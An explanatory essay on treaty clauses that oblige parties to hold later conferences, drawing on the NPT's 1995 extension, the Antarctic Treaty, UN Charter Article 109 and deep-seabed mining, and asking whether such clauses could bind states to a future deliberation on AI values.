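# Treaty clauses that require a later conference, and whether one could oblige a future deliberation on AI values

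## How a treaty can oblige its parties to meet again

In many treaties, the parties settle what they can now and bind themselves to hold a later conference, where they will review, extend or replace the terms. States have written such clauses into agreements on nuclear weapons, Antarctica and the climate. People who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to consider whether a treaty could also ensure that states return to contested questions about the values of AI systems after agreeing to postpone them.

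Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a plain-English draft treaty in its work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under the treaty, a coalition of states would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The treaty is provisional: "definitive arrangements" are due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought gives part of its reasoning in a companion note, where it argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, so its governing arrangements should be explicitly interim.

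An alignment target is the set of values, instructions or interests that developers build an AI system to serve. Choosing the target is a separate problem from the technical one of getting a system to serve it reliably. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of an AI instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. Someone has to decide beforehand what it should do when an order may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses.

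Deferred value deliberation is a plan to give the first very powerful AI systems a minimal alignment target and settle the contested value questions later. (The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have called an extended period of such deliberation the "long reflection".) States might defer, for example, the question of whether digital beings, meaning AI systems that may have experiences and interests of their own, should have legal rights. The case for waiting is that states would probably answer this question badly today, because nobody knows the criteria for consciousness in a machine and familiar political rules do not carry over easily. Forethought points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. But while states wait, companies might train their systems to deny that they have interests or to prefer servitude,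 which would spoil some of the evidence that a later conference would need.

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer practically reverse a choice. Rulers have always had to worry about losing their supporters' loyalty, but an army or civil service of AI systems, with the same values copied unchanged from one generation to the next, might end that worry permanently. Deferring a question makes sense only if it stays open during the wait, and *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that it can't. According to the essay, an aligned superintelligence either has locked-in values, which leaves people nothing to defer, or obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. The second possibility seems to leave more room for deferral than the essay allows, but whoever gives the instructions would control the deferred question, so a treaty would have to bind those people.

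This is a problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could each promise now to share power if it reaches superintelligence first, since a guaranteed fifth of all power and resources is worth more to either than a one-in-five chance of everything. But once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. A promise to attend a conference on AI values could face the same problem.

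### The five parts of a conference clause

Suppose that nine states around a lake sign a fishing treaty. They cannot agree on lasting shares of the catch, so they put provisional shares in an annex and add this clause:

> Ten years after this Treaty enters into force, the Depositary shall convene a conference of all the Parties to decide each Party's share of the annual catch. The conference shall decide by a two-thirds majority of the Parties. Until it decides, the shares in Annex A remain in force. A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only after the conference has closed.

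The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's official documents and circulates notices. The rest of the clause has five parts.

The trigger is the date, request, vote or event that activates the duty to hold a conference. Here it is a date, and the depositary must act without waiting for a request. If the drafters had written "if a majority of the Parties so request", five of the nine states would have to request the conference when year ten arrived, so five states content with their shares could prevent it by doing nothing.

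What the parties must do at the conference also depends largely on the clause's verb. The lake states must "decide" the shares. If the clause required them only to "review" the shares, they could fulfil it by meeting and exchanging complaints, without deciding anything. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 uses both verbs. One article provides for conferences to review how the treaty is operating, and another provides for a conference to decide how long it will remain in force.

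The decision rule is the share of parties that must agree before the conference can decide. Under a two-thirds rule, six of nine parties must agree. Under consensus, which means adoption without a vote when no party formally objects, one state could block any change. A conference vote alone may not be enough to change the treaty's terms. At a review conference under *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a majority can approve an amendment, but the amendment enters into force only when every party entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings has ratified it.

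The default outcome applies if the conference does not take place or reaches no decision. In the lake treaty, the default is that Annex A continues. Combined with the decision rule, this makes the clause look weaker, because any four states that do well under Annex A can vote against every proposal and keep their shares indefinitely. If all fishing had to stop until the conference decided, all nine states would have a strong reason to settle, but those that could go longest without fish would have the advantage. Drafters sometimes leave out the default. The NPT's extension clause, for example, lets the conference choose between indefinite continuation and further fixed periods, but has no express rule for what happens if it fails to choose.

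Finally, a treaty can give its parties a right to leave. The lake treaty binds every party until the conference has closed, then lets any that are dissatisfied leave on a year's notice. Exit clauses are common. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60 per cent had one, though fewer than half of the security agreements did. He treats them as a kind of insurance, since states sign more readily and accept deeper obligations when they know they can get out if the treaty turns out badly. But if exit is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will put less into the treaty from the start. If it is too hard, some states will refuse to sign, or will sign and later break the terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues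 that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving harder. In a conference clause, the timing of exit also matters. A party that may leave before the conference can escape a decision it foresees, and one that may leave afterwards can use the threat of leaving while the others are still bargaining.

### The main forms

Drafters have combined these parts in five main ways.

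- Periodic review: the parties hold a review conference at set intervals to assess how the treaty is working, with or without power to change it, as under the NPT, where the interval is five years.
- One-time extension decision: an extension conference must decide how long the treaty will remain in force, as the NPT required twenty-five years after its entry into force.
- Review on request: no conference takes place until a party asks for one, as under the Antarctic Treaty, where that right began after thirty years.
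- Standing conference of the parties (COP): the treaty creates a permanent decision-making body that meets at regular intervals, as in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the United Nations climate treaty, whose COP meets every year unless it decides otherwise.
- Interim agreement with a promised successor: the parties accept provisional terms and undertake to negotiate lasting ones, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for strategic offensive arms in the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, reproduces.

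The forms put very different amounts of pressure on a single meeting. SALT I gave its parties five years to agree on a replacement before its provisional limits expired. A COP that fails to agree one year will meet again the next, so failure matters less and delay is easier. Review on request creates no pressure until some government wants a conference enough to ask for one.

### Why states write such clauses

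Sometimes the parties do not yet know how their treaty will work. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos compares an agreement to an experience good, whose quality a buyer learns only by using it. Prices and technologies also change after signature, in ways that no government controls. Koremenos had argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that a state that expects such changes may refuse to commit itself at all. A limited term insures the state against being stuck with a bad bargain.

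Koremenos's evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. One set of coders recorded the problems the states faced and another recorded the terms they wrote, so that knowing one would not bias judgement of the other. About 60 per cent of the agreements involved high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperating. More than half had a finite term, and Koremenos reports strong statistical support for the prediction that finite terms go with high uncertainty. This evidence concerns how long agreements last, so it bears most directly on extension decisions and interim agreements, and only loosely on a permanent treaty with a review attached. Also, if results vary widely for reasons unrelated to the treaty, the parties may reach the conference knowing little more about the treaty's effects than when they signed.

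The other reason is that the parties cannot settle some disagreement now, and one side agrees to a future conference to get the treaty signed. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee, and a country's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil, Colombia and other South American producers wanted to fix their dominant shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. The parties settled on an agreement of limited duration with a provision for renegotiation. Exporters redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

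Koremenos concludes that the limited term made the commitment credible. Every state had an interest in keeping to the agreement for a few years, and none had to rely on the others to permanently honour quotas that the growing producers would soon resent. But the coffee states had advantages that other treaty-makers may lack. Importing countries policed the quotas, and the United States took part for Cold War reasons, since it feared that unstable prices would wreck the economies of its Latin American neighbours.

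The two motives call for different drafting. When all the parties are unsure how a treaty will work, a duty to review it may be enough, because they all gain from correcting a mistake. A party that has signed terms it dislikes needs a conference with a duty to decide, and a guarantee that those terms won't continue indefinitely if the conference reaches no decision. The African coffee producers had both in practice, since the old quotas expired with the agreement and cooperation could continue only under a new one.

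### Four meanings of "the clause worked"

When diplomats or historians say that a conference clause worked, they may mean that the conference met, that it took up the promised question, that it reached a decision, or that the parties carried the decision out. A clause can work in the earlier senses but not the later ones. The lake states might meet on time in year ten but spend the whole fortnight on water pollution instead of the catch. They might debate the catch but split five to four, one vote short of the six they need. Or six might vote for new shares while the other three keep fishing as before.

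The first test is the easiest to check and the easiest to read too much into, because states that want a conference can usually hold one without any clause. For example, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty with full meeting rights may amend it at any time if they all agree. A meeting is better evidence that the clause had an effect when at least one party would have preferred to stay away.

The third test also needs care, because a decision to change nothing can look the same from outside as a failure to decide. If six lake states meet to review the shares in Annex A, their boats will have the same quotas next season whether the states vote to keep the shares or run out of time, but only the vote settles the question that the parties promised to settle.

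## What starts the conference: a request, a vote or an event

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a fixed date for its extension conference, so the parties had to meet even if no one asked. Under other treaties, a conference depends on a request from one party, a vote among all of them, or an outside event. A prominent example of each has so far produced no conference, without any breach of a treaty. No state has requested one under the Antarctic Treaty. The members of the United Nations voted for one in 1955 but never chose a date. The parties to the law of the sea convention gave theirs up before the event that would have started it.

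### A request: the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and others did not accept the claims. Under Article IV, a state does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's by signing, and no state may make a new claim while the treaty is in force. The treaty has no end date, so this arrangement could last for ever, but Article XII gives states a way to reopen it.

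Only the consultative parties, the states entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings, can start that process. They are the twelve original signatories and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. There are 29 of them. Other states can join the treaty but have no say in the decisions of those meetings.

Under paragraph 2 of Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty, a review goes through five steps:

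1. Once thirty years have passed since the treaty entered into force, which happened on 23 June 1961, any one consultative party may ask for a conference by writing to the depositary, the United States. It needs no seconder and need not give a reason.
2. A conference of all the parties must then meet "as soon as practicable" to review how the treaty is operating. The article does not name a convener, although the depositary, which receives the request, is the obvious one.
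3. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, as long as that includes a majority of the consultative parties.
4. The United States sends the amendment to all the parties. It enters into force only when every consultative party has ratified it.
5. If the amendment is still not in force two years after the United States sent it out, any party may give notice that it is leaving the treaty. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after that.

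If all 29 consultative parties attended, one could start the conference and 15 could supply the majority needed from their group, but all 29 would have to ratify any amendment. A single government could therefore block an amendment, though at some risk. The treaty has no general right of withdrawal, but under the fifth step a government's refusal to ratify would let every other party leave. The majority could therefore threaten to leave if one government refused.

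Article XII gives much less to a government that only wants to leave the treaty. Such a government can force a conference by itself, but it gains the right to leave only if a majority there approves an amendment that then fails to enter into force. If the conference approves nothing, every party stays bound. Parties without consultative status can vote at the conference, but they cannot request one or block ratification. If an amendment enters into force and they do not ratify it within two years, the article treats them as having left.

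No party has requested a conference since the right to do so arose in 1991. An amendment needs the consent of every consultative party with or without a conference, so a conference would add only a wider audience, a majority vote that might embarrass the minority, and a possible way to leave the treaty. A consultative party that is content with the treaty has reason to avoid all three. States outside the consultative group have less stake in the present arrangement, but they have no right to request a conference.

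### Did the right to ask help to settle the mining dispute?

An unused clause may still have had an effect if governments changed their behaviour to keep others from using it. According to one explanation of the Antarctic mining ban, Article XII had such an effect. In October 1991, less than four months after the right to a review arose, states signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), known as the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research.

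The 1959 treaty has no provision on minerals. A state that disliked how the others were handling minerals could have used a review conference to reopen the rest of the treaty too. The foreword to Frank Klotz's study of US policy in Antarctica, written shortly before 1991, describes the treaty as open to major revision that year and possibly even elimination. That overstates the danger, since no majority at a review conference could have changed the treaty unless every consultative party ratified the change, though governments may respond just as readily to an exaggerated danger.

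The parties would also have needed a new agreement on minerals even if Article XII had never existed, because the first one they negotiated failed. In 1988, after six years of talks, the consultative parties agreed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could not enter into force unless the states that claimed territory ratified it, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused and pressed for a ban instead. June 1991 was not a deadline, because nothing in the treaty lapsed then.

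A historian would need to find a government that conceded on mining because it feared a request to confirm the explanation. Klotz's foreword is evidence only that people expected one. The date may well have hurried a settlement the parties were already seeking, but it probably did no more.

The last stage of the bargaining shows how seriously governments took review clauses. A draft of April 1991 required all the consultative parties to agree to any modification of the Protocol. The United States insisted on looser terms, and the negotiators rewrote the clause.

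### What changes in 2048

The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998, and fifty years after that date any consultative party can request a review conference. If nobody requests one in 2048, the mining ban will continue as before. Many people believe the ban expires that year, but the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, points out that neither the treaty nor the Protocol has a termination date.

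If a state does request a conference, amending the Protocol takes higher majorities than amending the treaty. Under Article 25 of the Protocol, a conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were consultative parties when the Protocol was adopted in 1991. Three-quarters of the consultative parties at the time must then ratify the amendment, including all of the original 26. There are now 29 consultative parties, and three-quarters of them is 22, so ratification by the original 26 already meets the three-quarters requirement. That would change only if the number of consultative parties rose to 35.

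The mining ban also continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed method for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions. Any state's proposal to the conference to lift the ban must therefore include a replacement regime, which must safeguard the interests of states on every side of the long-standing territorial dispute.

In 1991 the United States mainly obtained a way to leave the Protocol. If the conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment is not in force three years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after that. Even if a state sent its request on the first possible day and the conference met at once, no party could leave by this route before 2053. At least 20 of the original 26 would first have to vote for a mining regime. A state that left would still belong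 to the Antarctic Treaty, which does not itself forbid mining.

So the clause protects the ban well against a few impatient states, but less well against a large majority that wants to mine. One of the 26 could block the majority's amendment by refusing to ratify it, but three years after its adoption, the others could give notice and leave.

Neither conference is expected, and both agreements remain in force in 2026. Any consultative party has had the right to call a review of the treaty for 35 years, but the parties won't have the corresponding right under the Protocol for another 22. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) presents the parties' 2016 meeting in Santiago as an occasion to reflect on the Protocol's importance. At that meeting, they adopted a resolution confirming their commitment to the ban. The resolution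 would not stop a government from asking for a review in 2048, but it would make the request more awkward.

### A vote: the United Nations Charter

The founders of the United Nations wrote a review conference into its Charter because of the veto. The great powers had agreed that each permanent member of the Security Council could block the Council's decisions, and many smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference of 1945. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, describes the review clause as a compromise with the states worried about the veto, which received a promise that the members would review the Charter within ten years.

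In Article 109(3) of the UN Charter, the smaller states won a guaranteed vote on whether to hold a review conference, but no guarantee that it would be held. If no such conference had met before the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. The conference would take place if a majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council, which had eleven at the time, voted for it. In any other year the Assembly would need a two-thirds majority.

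The tenth session opened in September 1955. The Eisenhower administration wanted the conference, but few other governments did. The US Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, an internal document since published, acknowledged that no substantial number of states had strongly demanded one. Most governments blamed the weaknesses of the United Nations on its members' policies, which a new Charter would not change, and they expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify anything that affected the veto.

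The Americans had mixed motives. In the position paper, they hoped that world opinion might push Moscow into ratifying a few amendments. According to the US Department of State's *Minutes of the Eighth Meeting of the Delegation to the Tenth Session* (1955), Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, was enthusiastic because the two or three years before a conference would offer chances to expose and embarrass the Soviet Union. The United States had no firm proposals for the Charter and wanted to keep the substance out of the debate. In August the American mission complained, in a *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*, that many members were asking what the conference would be for.

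Britain was against the idea. In June its delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, had told Lodge that London opposed any definite decision that year. The British did not advocate using Article 108, the ordinary amendment procedure, but they pointed out that it was available to members who wanted a particular change, such as a larger Security Council. They thought it suited specific aims better than a conference on the whole Charter. Lodge reported this in another telegram and added that the British had missed the point, because only a conference could build enough public pressure to discourage a Soviet veto.

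The British proposed the phrase that decided the outcome, "at an appropriate time". In September they gave the Americans a draft resolution saying it "would be desirable" to hold a conference at such a time. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* reproduces the draft alongside an American alternative, which simply decided that the conference should be held. A few weeks later the department instructed its delegation to have the British phrase removed from a revised text. It objected that the words weakened the decision in principle and warned that under the British formula a conference was unlikely before 1960. By mid-October the two governments had agreed that the conference "shall be held", as the Americans wanted, but "at an appropriate time", as the British wanted.

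They also had to agree on the committee that would recommend a date. Britain wanted 15 members and the United States 17, and both were counting likely supporters and opponents of Charter review. The State Department calculated that the British list, if it included Belgium, would contain six opponents, five supporters and four moderates. The sponsors eventually avoided the choice by putting every member of the United Nations on the committee.

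The Assembly debated the phrase on 21 November. The UN General Assembly's *547th Plenary Meeting* (1955) records Dixon assuring members that the committee could report in 1957 that the time had not yet come. Prince Wan of Thailand, a co-sponsor, argued that the Assembly should act while a simple majority was enough, since a later decision would need two-thirds. V. K. Krishna Menon of India did not want to bind future sessions at all and would have preferred to say that a conference "may" take place. He said the time might come in a hundred years, in two years or in six months, and that the word "appropriate" covered all of these.

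The Assembly adopted the resolution by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against it, as did Syria, and India abstained. The United Nations had 60 members at the time, so 43 votes exceeded two-thirds of the whole membership, and the resolution did not need the easier majority that the smaller states had bargained for in 1945. Article 109(3) did, however, put the subject on the agenda. Without it, the British might have persuaded enough governments to leave the subject alone.

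*Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* records that the Council agreed on 16 December by nine votes to one. The Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. The Soviet vote would have vetoed an ordinary substantive resolution, but it did not block this one because Article 109 requires only the votes of any seven members.

The committee never found an appropriate time for the conference. The Assembly renewed its mandate in 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965 (Sharei, *Reviving Article 109*). In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee in existence but set no date for another report. Its rapporteur, the Austrian diplomat Kurt Waldheim, explained that any member could ask the Secretary-General to convene it. Canada asked whether one member's request would be enough, and the chairman replied that the Secretary-General would first consult the others and would convene the committee only if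 they found it desirable (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference*, 1967). Twelve years after the vote, a government that wanted the conference therefore had to ask the Secretary-General to consult the other members about convening the committee, which might then recommend a date.

The Charter required an agenda item and a vote, and both took place, so no state had violated it. A breach of the 1955 resolution is also hard to show, because a member can still claim that the appropriate time for a conference has not come.

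The veto probably explains much of the delay, even though it did not apply to the decision to hold the conference. Under Article 109(2), a conference can recommend a change by a two-thirds vote, but the change takes effect only when two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments that expected Moscow to refuse ratification had little reason to spend effort on calling a conference, and the Americans found this scepticism in 1955. Making a conference easier to call does not help much if governments expect its decisions to fail.

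Sharei thinks this reasoning too gloomy and points to the enlargement of the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. When the Assembly adopted the amendment in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against it and the United States and Britain abstained. All four had ratified it within 20 months, as membership of the United Nations grew and holding out became embarrassing. The case shows that a permanent member's vote in the Assembly is a poor guide to what it will ratify. But it is weaker evidence for a review conference, because the members made the change through Article 108, which the British had considered better suited to this kind of change, and the pressure that Lodge thought only a conference could generate arose without one.

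Civil society organisations that had met in Nairobi in 2024 launched the Article 109 Coalition in 2025 to campaign for a conference. Sharei argues that the 1955 decision is still legally valid because no later vote has withdrawn it. If he is right, members need only set a date, though they might disagree about the majority needed, because Article 109(3) does not mention dates. A new decision under Article 109(1) would be safer. It now requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of 193 members, and any nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council.

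Bellion-Jourdan wants the campaigners to begin with a better negotiating process. He suggests that too much attention to the veto and the Cold War undermined the earlier attempt and could stop this one too. The American papers suggest a different cause. The sponsors in 1955 tried hard to avoid discussing substance, and other governments grew doubtful partly because nobody could tell them what the conference was supposed to change.

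### An event: mining the deep seabed

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea includes rules for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Industrialised states wanted access for their mining companies, and developing states wanted an international body to mine on behalf of everyone. Under the compromise, a company applying to a new International Seabed Authority would propose a site big enough for two mines and leave one for the Authority's own enterprise or for developing countries. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so nobody knew whether the scheme would work.

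Article 155 therefore postponed the review until there was some experience to examine. The Authority's assembly had to convene a conference fifteen years after 1 January of the year in which commercial production first began under an approved plan of work. The conference was to consider whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole and prevented monopolies, and whether states had shared the benefits fairly.

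The conference also had the unusual power to change the mining rules over a state's objection. It was to seek consensus first, but if it had not agreed on a system after five years, it could adopt amendments during the following twelve months by a vote of three-quarters of the parties. The amendments would bind every party one year after three-quarters had ratified them, including parties that had voted against them. They could not affect existing mining contracts or the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind.

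President Ronald Reagan gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting the convention in 1982, and most industrialised states stayed out. By the early 1990s the convention was close to the number of ratifications it needed, but few of the countries with the money and technology to mine had ratified it. To persuade them to join, governments negotiated an agreement on implementing the seabed provisions, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994, less than four months before the convention entered into force.

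Under the 1994 agreement, paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 of Article 155, which contained the trigger and the voting rules for the review, "shall not apply". Instead, the Authority's assembly may review the system at any time if the council, a smaller body of 36 states, recommends it. The agreement thus replaced a duty triggered by an event with an option that both bodies must choose to use.

Under the convention's ordinary procedure, an amendment to the seabed rules still binds all parties, including dissenters, once three-quarters have ratified it. But the council must first approve the amendment by consensus, so any council member can block it before the wider membership votes. With this veto available, the industrialised states had less to fear from the same ratification rule.

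Even if Article 155 had stayed in force, its fifteen-year period would not have begun by the end of 2025, 43 years after states adopted the convention. By then the Authority had approved contracts only for exploration, and its members were still arguing over the rules for commercial mining.

The definition of the event could also have caused trouble. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for a permit to mine the international seabed under American law. The United States has never joined the convention. If the company mined with only an American permit, commercial production would have started in practice, but not "under an approved plan of work", so the old clause's waiting period would not have begun.

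### How a conference can fail to start without a breach

Suppose the fishing treaty set no fixed date for the conference, and its nine lake states had to choose one of these triggers instead. If any one state may ask for the conference, all nine have to stay silent to prevent it. If the conference needs a majority vote, five states can prevent it. If it depends on an event, such as the yearly catch falling below a thousand tonnes, the states that count the fish may be able to prevent it by themselves.

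On this arithmetic, a request by one party is the hardest trigger to block, so the absence of a review conference under the Antarctic Treaty is better evidence of what states want than the delay at the United Nations. Every consultative party has had the power to start a review since 1991, and each has evidently preferred not to. But this doesn't show what the parties without that power want. A request clause helps only the states that can use it, so drafters worried about a dissatisfied minority have to check that the minority can make a request.

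A vote is more vulnerable because the states that would lose from a conference can help decide whether it happens, and they can prevent it without defeating the proposal outright. In 1955 Britain could not get the Assembly to drop the conference, but it got the words "at an appropriate time" into the resolution, and that was enough to keep the conference from being held. Article 109(3) fixed the session at which members would vote and the majority they would need, but it did not require them to set a date.

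If a conference depends on an event, the event may never happen, or the parties may disagree about whether it has. A treaty that made a conference depend on an AI system reaching some level of capability would have the same problems. Waiting also gives states that fear the conference time to negotiate it away, and the seabed case shows that they can do this lawfully if the others want their participation badly enough. Drafters can deal with the first two problems by adding a latest date, as the draft AGI treaty does with its 2045 deadline, but the parties can still agree to amend that date.

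## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: the 1995 extension and the reviews since

Unlike the conferences that never met, the extension conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a date fixed in advance. It opened in New York on 17 April 1995 and made the treaty permanent on 11 May. Many states disliked this decision but did not block it, and diplomats still argue about whether those states gave up their best way to hold the nuclear powers to their promises.

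Granoff's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2021) describes the treaty as a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them (Article II) and to accept international inspections as proof. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes (Article IV). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI), a duty that the International Court of Justice has since interpreted.

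### A clause for reviewing and a clause for extending

Article VIII(3) required one review conference, five years after the treaty entered into force, to check whether the parties were fulfilling the treaty's purposes. After that, a majority of the parties could obtain another conference every five years by asking the depositary governments. They did so each time, and in 1995 they decided that the reviews should continue every five years. A review conference can assess the treaty and recommend action, but it cannot change the text.

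Article X(2) provided for a single conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, "to decide whether the Treaty shall continue in force indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the parties would decide.

The article does not list termination as an option, though some accounts add it as a third. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005), a history by Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, and Randy Rydell, a United Nations disarmament official, explains that the parties met to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to. A majority could still have come close to ending it by choosing a single short period. In theory that period could have lasted only months or days, as *What Happens to Safeguards if the NPT Goes?* points out.

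Article X(2) has no rule for a conference that fails to decide, and its wording supports two opposite conclusions. On one view, the treaty would have lapsed, because an "additional" fixed period implies that the first 25 years were also a fixed period that would run out. On the other, it would have stayed in force until the parties decided, because the article sets no expiry date and provides only for ways to continue. A deadlocked conference could then have adjourned and tried again. At least one government took expiry seriously. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Algeria's delegate said his country had joined when the treaty's validity was "nearing expiration".

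The parties never had to settle the question, but no state could be sure that the treaty would survive a failed conference. This put pressure on every state that wanted to keep the treaty.

### Why the first term was 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a permanent treaty, but *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy in 1995, notes that even together they had been unable to get one in the original negotiations. Italy and West Germany were among the states that objected. They had civil nuclear industries and did not know whether inspections would put those industries at a disadvantage, how many other states would join, or whether the alliances that protected them would last. The 25-year term was a compromise between permanence and the shorter commitment such states preferred.

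Koremenos sees a limited term as a chance to learn how an agreement works. She has built a formal model of this kind of choice, with the NPT as her main case. In the model, states weigh the value of learning against the burden of renegotiating. If the first term settles their main doubts about how the agreement divides the gains, they have little reason to schedule another trial. The model therefore fits a clause that provides for one extension conference and lets it make the agreement permanent.

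South Africa's preparations for 1995 look much like the learning in the model. The country had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. Peter Goosen, its chief negotiator on the subject, described them in an interview for Welsh's *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995). Officials found that fewer states than before were close to having a bomb, and that the treaty had been violated only twice in 25 years. They concluded that it had largely worked.

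Malaysia drew a different lesson from the same 25 years. Its delegate told the conference that the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000. The model fits Malaysia's complaint less well, because Article X(2) let the parties decide only how long the treaty would last, not renegotiate how it divided its benefits. Amending the treaty would have required the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states under a separate article. A government that wanted better terms therefore had to bargain for them outside the treaty's text, offering its vote on the extension in return.

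### Three drafts and a dispute about voting

Accounts of the 1995 conference differ on how many states took part. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reports in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) that 174 adopted the decision. Jean du Preez, who was in the South African delegation, writes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that eleven parties were missing. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists 175 participating parties by name, and Dhanapala gave the same figure from the chair on 11 May. The treaty had 178 parties, and Article X(2) required a majority of all of them, not only those present. A decision therefore needed the support of 90, although du Preez puts the number at 89.

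Canada led the campaign for indefinite extension. Its ambassador, Christopher Westdal, told Welsh that support would have to grow through momentum rather than compromise on the length of the extension. Canadian diplomats approached 74 undecided governments individually. Sixteen countries publicly supported indefinite extension in January, and 30 did by the end of the conference's first week. Canada's draft had 60 signatories a week later and 103 when it was submitted on 5 May. Westdal said that as the number rose, countries had more to lose by staying outside and less reason to stay there.

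The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, might have organised an alternative. Its members met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April and considered a renewable 25-year extension. Benin and South Africa led the support for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position. Canada then gained sponsors from among the movement's members.

By the deadline on 5 May, the conference had three drafts to consider.

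- Canada's draft extended the treaty indefinitely, without conditions. Eight more states joined the original 103 sponsors, for a total of 111.
- Mexico's draft also extended it indefinitely, but added demands on disarmament, a nuclear test ban and stronger reviews. An earlier version had left the length of the extension open.
- Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed successive periods of 25 years. Each would follow automatically unless the parties voted against it, and there would be a review and extension conference at the end of each period. Three more states joined them later.

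The parties had not agreed how they would vote on these drafts. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a secret ballot because it feared that powerful states would punish governments for their votes. The Western and Eastern groups wanted an open roll call. Before the conference opened, Iran had asked which proposal the parties would vote on first and what would happen if none won a majority. Indonesia suggested voting on all the proposals at once and dropping the least popular if another ballot was needed, and most delegations accepted this. The parties never agreed on secrecy, and the rules they finally adopted on 10 May left the conference to settle the matter if it needed a ballot.

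A secret ballot could have changed the result. Dhanapala and Rydell report that Mexico's draft appealed to many of Canada's own sponsors, so a simultaneous vote might have split the supporters of permanent extension. A government could also have sponsored Canada's draft in public to please Washington and voted for Indonesia's in private.

### How a majority became a decision without a vote

Dhanapala wanted to avoid any vote. A narrow majority would have been legally sufficient, but he feared that an open division would weaken confidence in the treaty. From the second week he held private consultations with about 25 delegations, including the nuclear-weapon states, the leaders of the main groups and the sponsors of all three drafts. He also met every delegation that had not declared its position. He found that a majority of states supported indefinite extension, but many of them also wanted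 more progress on disarmament.

South Africa had offered a way to combine the two. According to du Preez, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki decided at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April that the treaty was too important to risk with a limited extension. He proposed supporting a permanent extension together with a set of principles that would have moral weight without threatening the treaty's existence. Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo presented this idea and a plan for stronger reviews on 19 April, and Dhanapala asked the South Africans to draft the texts.

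On the extension itself, Dhanapala's draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. Some states objected that they could acknowledge the majority without agreeing with it, so he removed the words "by consensus". In the final text, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension".

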